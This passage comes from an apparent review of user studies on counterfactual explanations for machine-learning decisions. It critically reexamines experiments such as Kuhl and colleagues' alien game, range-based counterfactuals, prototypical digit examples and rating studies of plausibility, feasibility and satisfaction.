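The result was the opposite of the prediction. The gap between the groups changed over the rounds (p = .017 for the interaction). By the end, the closest group had larger packs on average, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. Over the whole game, the groups did not differ reliably (p = .112).

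The evidence from round 11 is weaker than it looks. Kuhl and colleagues state that they corrected their follow-up tests for multiple comparisons, but the p value of .012 for that round matches an uncorrected test (after switching back two t values that seem to have been swapped in the text). Correcting for 12 rounds would raise it to about .14. The difference in round 12 would still be significant after the same correction.

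The scoring may also have exaggerated the late gap, because the game multiplied the pack every round and so compounded small differences in diet. Ten aliens become 37 after five rounds if they grow by a factor of 1.3 each round, and 76 if they grow by a factor of 1.5, even if neither player learns anything more. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), by the same three researchers, describes a later version that added or subtracted up to ten aliens instead, to keep a few people with very large packs from having too much influence on the results.

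Pack size is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because under the rule as stated, a player who fed the aliens six leaves of every plant would get the best possible growth without knowing why. The later version prevented this by making the rule stop at five leaves of plant 2.

After the game, players said which plants had been relevant and which irrelevant, and rated the suggestions from 1 to 5. The score for each question about plants is how many of the five plants a player judged correctly, and guessing would average 2.5.

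| Measure | Closest | Training data | p value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant plants | 2.85 | 3.21 | .255 |
| Irrelevant plants | 3.13 | 3.18 | .643 |
| Suggestions were helpful | 3.70 | 3.64 | .968 |
| Suggestions were usable | 3.78 | 3.61 | .513 |

Both groups did better than guessing on the irrelevant plants, but only the training-data group did so on the relevant ones. The two groups' scores did not differ reliably, and the fact that only one group beat guessing is not good evidence of a difference between them. The results therefore do not show that the training-data group, which played worse, understood the rule better.

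The closest group could still have played well without understanding much. Of all the diets a player could choose, 59% already meet the condition on plants 4 and 5, and for those the closest suggestion changes only plant 2. A player who followed that advice might never find out that plants 4 and 5 mattered.

The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how much either kind helped. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* provides a partial baseline. It reports two smaller experiments (39 and 43 people analysed) that compared closest counterfactuals with no suggestions. In the first, growth depended on three plants, and the conditions on plants 4 and 5 both had to hold. Nobody in the group without suggestions had more than the minimum of two aliens by the last round, while the group with suggestions improved and was reliably ahead from round 9. In the second, only two plants mattered,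 and some people learned without help, but those with suggestions were ahead from round 5. Closest counterfactuals can therefore teach people something in this game. Whether training-data counterfactuals beat no suggestions is still unknown, because the rules and scoring differed between the two studies.

In all these games the suggested diets were better than the player's own. *For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) later compared examples of better and worse outcomes with 161 people and found that examples of better outcomes helped more. The study did not vary how plausible the counterfactuals were.

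### The missing prior knowledge

Kuhl and colleagues think the constraint failed because the players were novices in an invented world. A case from the training data may seem likely to someone who knows what such cases look like, but a new player doesn't know what aliens normally eat, so all suggested diets seem equally likely. But players could judge how similar a suggested diet was to the one they had chosen, and psychologists have found that people tend to rate more similar alternatives as more plausible. Kuhl and colleagues also suggest that a near miss may motivate people to improve, and that larger changes may be harder to take in.

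All of these are reasonable guesses, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. The survey results include no ratings of how plausible the suggestions seemed, so we don't even know whether the closest diets felt more plausible.

A simpler explanation is that no diet in the training data was more typical than any other. Kuhl and colleagues started with a list of 32,768 combinations of plants, each repeated 100 times, and trained the tree on a sample of 10,922 records. (The total implies eight possible amounts of each plant, although players could choose only seven.) They deliberately left out at least two thirds of the combinations, because otherwise the two kinds of counterfactual would rarely have differed. But the full list contained every combination equally often. If the sample was random, the data had no clusters, and the omitted diets were as typical as the included ones. The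 constraint would then have made the second group's suggestions more distant but no more typical, and even a player who knew the data well would have had no reason to find them more realistic.

So the experiment is a fair test of restricting counterfactuals to real cases when the data have no structure. It is much weaker evidence about loan applications or digits, where some combinations of features are common and others never occur.

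Testing the explanation from prior knowledge would require both a familiar and an unfamiliar domain. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) used both for another purpose. People saw 16 decisions with explanations, either from an app that judged whether someone was over the drink-drive limit or from one that judged whether a chemical was safe. They then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. When the app's decisions were correct, predictions were more accurate for drinking than for chemicals. When its decisions were wrong, predictions were less accurate for drinking, presumably because people relied on what they already believed.

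Celar and Byrne compared counterfactuals with causal explanations ("because he drank on a full stomach"). Repeating their experiment with closest and training-data counterfactuals instead would test whether Kuhl and colleagues are right. If they are, the advantage of the closest counterfactuals should shrink or reverse for drinking and persist for chemicals. An equal advantage in both domains would be evidence against their view. The data would need real clusters, and ideally some of the closest and training-data counterfactuals would be equally far from the query, so that distance alone couldn't produce the result.

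### Two methods in a similar game

*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) adapted the game to compare two methods that let people limit which changes a counterfactual may make. Players visited three planets and looked after one alien on each. They set a range for the number of leaves from each plant, within a budget, and could press a help button if they got no suitable diet. A logistic regression determined whether the alien was healthy.

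The first method, UFCE, searches for the nearest feasible cases within the player's ranges and changes at most three features. The second, DiCE, searches for several counterfactuals at once, favouring those that are close to the query and different from one another. Suffian and colleagues analysed data from 70 of the 101 participants: 20 who used UFCE, 26 who used DiCE and 24 who received no explanations.

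The UFCE group scored higher than the DiCE group (p = .022 after correction), and both scored higher than the third group. People who received explanations were also better at identifying the relevant plants, but UFCE and DiCE did not differ on this measure.

This comparison doesn't isolate any of the three readings. Both methods aim for closeness, but UFCE adds a neighbourhood of feasible cases and a limit on the number of changes, while DiCE adds a reward for diversity. Any of these additions could explain the gap. The score also may not measure learning, because the tool showed players a counterfactual diet and then fed it to the alien. A method that found good diets more often would raise the score even if players learned nothing, which would fit the lack of a difference on the plants.

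The study's lead author had helped to develop UFCE. Among participants who finished, the study excluded 10 of 36 in the DiCE group and 3 of 23 in the UFCE group. Suffian and colleagues warn that the study was too small to detect medium-sized effects reliably.

### Ranges instead of points

A counterfactual can also give a range for each feature instead of a single value. VanNostrand and colleagues compared the two kinds in their loan scenario with 252 people. In one example, the single-value version gives an income of $854 and the range version gives $412 to $1,013. Each person saw one version throughout, as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines.

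Participants answered 12 questions of three types. The first type asked which of three changes was most likely to get an application approved. The second showed a new application and asked whether the system would accept it. The third showed an accepted application and asked which feature, if changed slightly, was most likely to lead to a refusal. People given ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers, and people given points averaged 5.46. Ranges also raised people's confidence and their ratings of their own understanding of the system. The style of presentation did not reliably affect the number of correct answers.

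This large effect concerns how much information a counterfactual gives, not how plausible it is. VanNostrand and colleagues generated both versions with the same method, and neither was meant to be closer, more representative or more prototypical. The test also suited ranges because the explanation stayed on the screen. Someone asked about an income of $900 could see that it lay between $412 and $1,013, while someone who saw only $854 had to guess. The scores measure how well people can use an explanation while they can see it, not what they remember about the system afterwards.

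Of the 125 people given points, 45 said they judged an application by how close it was to the counterfactual. This can mislead them when the counterfactual lies on the boundary. In the worked example, the classifier refuses an application at (4.9, 4.9), which is only 0.14 away from the counterfactual at (5,5). Around the prototype, (9,3), it accepts everything within a distance of 1.41. People who judge by closeness might therefore make fewer mistakes with a typical counterfactual than with the closest one, though VanNostrand and colleagues didn't test this.

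Unlike players of the alien game, their participants also had prior expectations about the domain, which was loans. When asked how clear the explanations were, 69 of the 252 expressed confusion about why the system had chosen particular values. Some objected to advice that seemed backwards, such as asking for a larger loan to get approval. A familiar domain would probably also change how people respond to closest and data-constrained counterfactuals, but it might not favour the data-constrained ones.

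Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested ranges again with house prices. They randomly assigned 236 people to see no explanation, an importance score for each feature, single-point counterfactuals or ranges. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less.

In the first 20 trials, people saw the model's prediction, along with an explanation if their group received one, and then estimated the true price. People given ranges made smaller errors than people given no explanation. The advantage for people given points was slightly smaller and not statistically significant (p = .079). In the next 20 trials, people predicted the model's output before seeing it, and no group did reliably better than another. In the last part, people given ranges chose to rely on the model more often than people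 given no explanation, but only when they could see every feature of the house.

Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so their results don't support the abstract's claim that ranges are clearly superior. None of the explanations helped people in the one task that tested whether they could reproduce the model's behaviour. People could have improved in the first task only because they trusted the model, since copying its prediction would have given them a reasonable estimate.

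Unlike VanNostrand and colleagues, they used different methods for the two kinds of counterfactual, so proximity changed along with the amount of information. The point method finds the closest counterfactual. The range method looks for a box that covers 10% of each feature's scale and is meant to contain only valid counterfactuals, which keeps its centre away from the boundary. In the worked example, the closest possible centre for a box one unit wide on each side is (5.5, 5.5), which is 2.12 from the query, compared with 1.41 for the closest point counterfactual. If ranges do help, some of the benefit could come from this extra distance.

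### Typical members of a class

None of these studies varies prototypicality. The experiment that comes closest to testing it used examples from the class a network had predicted, not counterfactuals. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 English speakers to judge whether a network had correctly classified handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each of the 36 digits appeared with three examples of the predicted class, and half of the predictions were wrong.

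One group saw the three examples closest to the query in the network's representation. The other saw typical ones. To find these, Ford and Keane took the median of each pixel across the class as a prototype P, identified the regions of the image that mattered most for that class, and ranked each candidate N by

Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where each mask Mᵢ keeps one important region and blanks out the rest. In a separate check on 100 images, the typical examples were farther from the query than the nearest ones (6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). The experiment therefore exchanged proximity for prototypicality, as intended.

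| Measure | Nearest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong predictions (1–5, lower is better) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct predictions (1–5, higher is better) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Time per image | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

Typical examples helped people notice errors without making them doubt correct predictions. As in the alien game, people performed better, but their ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction did not differ reliably.

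Two other things changed with typicality. The selection used important regions of the image, so the benefit may come partly from showing the right features clearly. The formula also doesn't include the query, so every image with the same predicted class gets the same three examples unless the method first narrows the candidates to those near the query. The paper is unclear on whether it does. If it doesn't, people would have seen the same examples repeatedly, which could explain some of the gain in speed.

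The task also favoured typical examples. If a network mistakes a 6 for a 7, the nearest 7s look most like that 6 and so make the mistake seem reasonable, while a typical 7 makes the mismatch obvious. A counterfactual is instead meant to show what would have led to another classification, and resembling the query may help with that.

Even so, the result fits poorly with a broad version of the explanation from prior knowledge. These participants were also novices, yet they did better with examples chosen for how well they represented a class than with the closest ones. Someone who has never seen Kannada can still learn a digit's usual shape from three clear examples, but the alien diets had no usual form to learn.

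## Studies in which people rate or choose counterfactuals

Players of the alien game fed their packs better with one kind of counterfactual than with the other, but nobody asked them how plausible the counterfactuals seemed. Other researchers have asked people directly, by having them rate counterfactuals or choose between them.

### Ratings and computed measures

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether computed scores for counterfactuals agree with people's opinions. They used 85 counterfactuals, 25 or 30 from each of three datasets, which covered mushrooms (edible or poisonous), obesity (seven levels) and heart disease (present or absent). Each of 167 people saw 12 counterfactuals as tables with the changed features highlighted. For each one, they said whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each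 counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

Answers to the five questions were so similar that Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one score for overall quality. A single factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the answers. People who found an explanation plausible usually also found it satisfying and detailed enough, so we can learn little from the study about plausibility in particular.

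They compared the ratings with seven measures. The first two are the counterfactual's distance from the query and the number of features changed. The third is its distance to the nearest training cases of any class. Two more measure support for the target class, namely the trust score and an oracle score based on two classifiers' confidence. The last two are diversity, or how unrelated the changed features are to one another, and completeness, or how far the counterfactual changes the features that mattered most to the classifier. None of them measures closeness to a prototype.

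Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated reliably with overall quality (r = 0.307), accounting for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. Some of the trust score's correlation could come from differences between the datasets. The obesity data has seven classes, so another class is more likely to lie close by, which lowers the trust score however good the counterfactual is.

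### Which way the scale runs

The sign of these correlations is uncertain. People answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number was good. Liedeker and colleagues interpret their results as if a high number were good, but don't say whether they reversed the scale first. The average ratings they report look unreversed. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, and the other four lie between 2.12 and 2.20. If high numbers were good, people would have found these simple tables hard to understand, which seems unlikely. They may still have reversed the ratings before calculating the correlations.

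| Result | If high ratings are good | If high ratings are bad |
|---|---|---|
| All data: trust score, 0.307 | people preferred clearer support for the target class | people preferred weaker support |
| Mushrooms: distance, number of changes, distance to data and diversity, −0.38 to −0.64 | people preferred fewer, smaller changes and cases nearer the data | people preferred more, larger changes and cases farther from the data |
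| Obesity: trust score, diversity and completeness, 0.37 to 0.52 | people preferred clearer support and changes to important features | people preferred the opposite |

Liedeker and colleagues give the readings in the middle column. Either way, diversity correlated negatively with the ratings on the mushroom data and positively on the obesity data, so no single rule about diversity fits people's preferences on both. On the heart data, no measure correlated reliably with any rating. However, with 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could be expected to detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

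The measures also predicted ratings poorly in combination. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average rating and negative for doing worse than that. Random forests did best, with an average R² of −0.47. Liedeker and colleagues describe satisfaction on the heart data as a representative example, but random forests did better there than they did overall, averaging 0.07. The best combination reached 0.33, though the best of 127 attempts will look good partly by chance.

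The measures may still contain useful information despite these failures, because each model had only 20 or 24 counterfactuals to learn from. All 85 counterfactuals came from Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype-guided method, and their overall quality varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a scale three points wide, so the models had little variation to predict. The measures might do much better at telling Min-Edit's counterfactuals from real neighbours or prototypes than at ranking the results of one method.

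### Choosing between two counterfactuals

In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues showed 20 people 20 refused loan applications, each with two counterfactuals, and asked them to pick the more acceptable one. The applications had five features: income, credit score, employment, education and the amount requested. One counterfactual was closer to the application by ordinary distance, and the other by a distance weighted by how hard the researchers had decided each feature was to change.

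In Choudhury and colleagues' study, people chose the counterfactual that was closer by ordinary distance in 63.81% of cases. This result is mildly favourable to proximity, because guessing would give 50% and the other option was meant to be easier to carry out. Choudhury and colleagues instead treat it as evidence that proximity matches people's preferences poorly. They used only pairs in which the two distances disagreed about which counterfactual was closer, so the figure doesn't show how often people would choose the closer of any two counterfactuals.

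Participants' comments showed why the fixed weights had failed. One would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less. Another ranked credit score as the hardest feature to change, while a third ranked education as the hardest. Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran a second study with a separate set of weights for each person, using the distance

Σ wₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

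where wₖ is how hard that person finds it to change feature k. In the worked example, with the query at (4,4) and leaving out the ranges, (5,5), (6,4) and (4,6) all cost 2 if the weights are equal. For an applicant who finds x2 three times as hard to change as x1, they cost 4, 2 and 6.

Forty-one people took part in two interviews. The first used 25 pairs of counterfactuals to estimate each person's weights. The second included 15 new pairs, in which one counterfactual was closer by ordinary distance and the other was closer by the person's own weights. People chose the one closer by their own weights 80.2% of the time. They chose the one closer by ordinary distance only about 20% of the time, compared with about 64% in the pilot. How often people choose a counterfactual evidently depends a good deal on the alternative.

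The 80.2% is fairly strong evidence, because the weights came from earlier choices. However, it may show only that people prefer to change certain features. The model behind the weights estimates those preferences, and someone who always chose to borrow less, whatever the amounts, could produce much the same result.

People also had limits. One refused any target credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and weights in a two-stage model. It first rules out counterfactuals that exceed any of the person's limits, then picks the closest of the rest, using the person's weights to measure distance. If the applicant above can't raise x1 by more than 1.5, the model rules out (6,4) and picks (5,5).

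Choudhury and colleagues report that this model predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy (27 out of 32). The second interview contained 369 relevant scenarios, but in all except these 32, at most one option was acceptable and the second stage wasn't needed, so the figure doesn't test the first stage. With so few cases, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 68% to 93%, and as they acknowledge, they tested the model on the study they had used to develop it. Their claim of a 34% improvement over proximity compares these 32 cases with the pilot, which had different people and pairs. They don't report how ordinary proximity would have done on the same 32.

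The study supports a personal version of proximity as a guide to which advice people would accept. It couldn't test representativeness because the researchers generated each feature independently. The data therefore had no typical combinations of income and education for a counterfactual to match. They had also removed counterfactuals with implausible changes, such as a fall in income.

### Adding fit to the data

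House prices provide a better test, since people have some idea of what houses are like. Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Users’ Reality*, trained a network to put German houses into eight price ranges and generated counterfactuals by minimising

α / p(x′) + μ d(x, x′)

where p is the estimated density of all the data. The first term is large where houses like x′ are rare. For comparison, they adapted Wachter and colleagues' method to use the same search without the density term. The two versions also measured distance differently for features such as heating type, so density wasn't the only thing that changed.

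Forty-six students rated the realism and typicality of houses near their university on a scale from 0 to 3. Some houses were counterfactuals from the two methods, some were real, and some were fakes that combined randomly chosen values.

| House | Realism | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Density-guided counterfactual | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Closest counterfactual | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Real house | 1.70 | 1.44 |
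| Random combination | 1.06 | 0.82 |

Participants found the density-guided houses significantly more realistic and more typical than the closest ones, which is direct evidence that a computed density captures something people notice. The closest counterfactuals still did much better than the random combinations, probably because a small change to a real house leaves most of it intact. Their realism ratings were about two thirds of the way from those of the random houses to those of the real ones, even though they were generated without using density.

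Real houses averaged only 1.70 out of 3 for realism, slightly but not significantly below the density-guided counterfactuals. Restricting a method to real cases therefore doesn't guarantee that people will find its counterfactuals plausible.

When students also compared counterfactuals with the original houses, they tended to find the density-guided ones better suited to explaining the difference in price, but also more likely to differ in too many ways. Density-guided counterfactuals typically changed six features, compared with three for the closest ones. In both comparisons, the density-guided version was rated higher in 63% of pairs, but neither result was significant at the 5% level. The evidence is therefore stronger for the gain in realism than for the gain in suitability. In a later journal version, *User-centric explainable AI* (2022), Förster and colleagues report that people also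 found their counterfactuals more feasible.

These results fit Kuhl and colleagues' suggestion that realistic counterfactuals help only people who know the domain. But the students only gave their opinions of the houses, so they may not have learned any more about the network from the realistic ones.

Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022), in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, compared Wachter and colleagues' method with CARE. CARE looks for counterfactuals that lie near real cases and connect to them, keeps related features consistent, and respects limits on what a person can change. Of 135 people, 113 (84%) preferred CARE.

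The design favoured CARE in two ways. Everyone saw CARE's explanation first, and it contained five suggestions while the other method's contained one. Spreitzer and colleagues argue that showing CARE first let people judge it without being influenced by the other method. It did, but the other method's single suggestion may have looked meagre after CARE's five.

The separate results for the two datasets suggest that CARE's advantage may come more from offering more options and avoiding impossible changes than from fit with the data. About half of the participants saw predictions of whether a student would pass a course. On these data, CARE did better on every question with a rating scale or a single choice, including whether the person could realistically act on the advice. Wachter and colleagues' method had often suggested that the student should be younger, which is impossible. The other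 participants saw predictions of whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For these predictions, the method often suggested being older, which happens without any effort, and CARE was reliably ahead only on the two questions about the number and variety of suggestions.

*Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Černý, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating fit, and its result is different. In the study, 20 bank customers saw merchants that a program had recommended based on their card payments. Each counterfactual listed merchants to remove from the customer's history so that the recommended one would fall in the ranking. Only some versions used a model of how likely the altered history was. Customers rated how much sense each explanation made on a scale from 1 to 6.

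| Version | Fall of five places guaranteed? | Likelihood model | Average number of merchants listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | detailed tags | 4.4 |
| B | yes | none | 4.0 |
| C | no | none | 3.0 |
| D | no | broad categories | 3.4 |
| E | no | detailed tags | 3.5 |

C, D and E differ only in the likelihood model, and customers rated C, which had no likelihood model, significantly higher than the other two. A and B also differ only in the likelihood model, but both guarantee a fall, and their ratings did not differ reliably. The likelihood model therefore didn't raise ratings in either comparison, although the paper treats likelihood as the definition of plausibility.

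Length may explain part of this, since customers said they preferred shorter lists and C had the shortest. But length can't easily explain all of it, because A had the longest lists and its ratings weren't reliably worse than C's. The difference may also arise because the model evaluated the purchase history left after the removals, whereas customers saw the merchants to remove. Customers can tell whether a supermarket has anything to do with a recommended café, but probably not whether the rest of their year's payments would be typical of the bank's customers.

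C only lowered the recommended merchant's score, so the merchant might have kept its place if other merchants' scores fell too. Customers couldn't see this weakness. When Černý and colleagues tested this kind of condition on public data, about 30% of the counterfactuals left the item among the top recommendations. Customers may therefore have given the highest ratings to explanations that were sometimes invalid.

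### Qualities that go with satisfaction

Unlike comparisons of whole methods, CounterEval gives some idea of which qualities people care about. It contains 30 counterfactuals, which 206 people rated on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, mostly from 1 to 6. In one counterfactual, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

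*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 196 people who rated counterfactual explanations. Ratings of seven qualities together accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Feasibility (whether the person could make the changes) and trust (belief that the changes would work) mattered most. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point on either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction. Completeness came next, at 0.17. The five qualities other than feasibility and trust accounted for 58% of the variation on their own.

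None of the seven is proximity, representativeness or prototypicality. Feasibility is closest to the "right features" that Keane and colleagues found in their survey, but feasibility depends on the person as much as on the data. A counterfactual can be close and fit the data well but still score badly on feasibility, as one that lowers the student's age would.

Comparing the 76% with Liedeker and colleagues' much weaker results is unfair to the computed measures. In CounterEval, the same person gave all eight ratings, and someone who likes an explanation will tend to rate it highly on everything. The researchers had also altered some of the counterfactuals to make them vary more in quality, which tends to strengthen correlations. The ratings also can't show that making a counterfactual more feasible would make people more satisfied.

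Domnich and colleagues also conclude that complexity is largely independent of the other qualities, so more detail need not reduce satisfaction. This is hard to judge because their complexity scale ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. Satisfied people mostly gave ratings near 0, while dissatisfied people more often used the extremes. A linear analysis can miss this pattern because the two extremes cancel out, so complexity may matter a good deal to satisfaction even though the correlation between them is small.

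### Realistic, achievable or convincing

People asked whether a counterfactual is plausible can interpret the question in at least three ways. They may judge whether such a case could exist, as the students did with houses, or whether they could achieve it themselves, as loan applicants are likely to. They may also judge whether they believe the explanation. Liedeker and colleagues asked whether the "provided explanation" was plausible, which suggests the third interpretation, but participants could reasonably have used any of the three.

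The answers can differ for the same counterfactual. If x2 again stands for years of schooling in the worked example, the application at (9,3) is realistic, but the applicant at (4,4) can't achieve it. Whether it is convincing depends on what the applicant believes about the bank. An applicant who thinks banks care only about x1 may find it very convincing, although this classifier adds the two features together.

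Convincingness is the most troublesome of the three, because an accurate explanation of a bad classifier may well sound wrong. If a network judges houses by their number of parking spaces, a counterfactual that changes only the parking spaces is accurate, but people who know about houses will probably rate it as unsuitable. One that also adds a renovation will seem more sensible and hide the fault. Förster and colleagues' question about suitability has this problem, because students could compare the changes only with their own ideas about prices.

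People also use counterfactuals for different purposes. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou distinguish users who want guidance for a decision from those who want to understand a model's behaviour or test its robustness. An average rating across a mixed group may therefore not represent any of these users.

### Liking and understanding

In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, drawings of other objects didn't always improve people's opinion of the program. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) suggest this is because the drawings sometimes exposed the program's limitations and surprised people. Someone who learns that the program confuses avocados with pears has learned something true about it, but may reasonably think less of it. The study measured how well people felt they understood the program, so it can't show which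 examples taught them more.

Examples can also make people judge a classifier too generously. In two experiments with 349 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) found that explanations by example made a classifier's mistakes seem more correct. Ford and Keane's study of Kannada digits dealt with this by counting low ratings of wrong predictions as a success, but satisfaction ratings can't be scored this way because they have no right answer.

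The clearest evidence that people don't always prefer the explanations that help them most comes from *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications an algorithm had refused, and picked courses for them to take before reapplying. Some received a counterfactual and others a plain list of the features that had counted most. The two groups were about equally successful at getting students accepted. When the counterfactual's advice fitted badly with the course timetable, which the algorithm did not take into account, counsellors with the plain list got their students accepted sooner. In a second experiment, a list that also showed how much each feature mattered did not do significantly better than the plain one. In a third, counsellors who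 received two counterfactuals got more students accepted than those with the plain list, but took longer to do so when the advice fitted badly with the timetable. Participants liked the plain list least in all three experiments.
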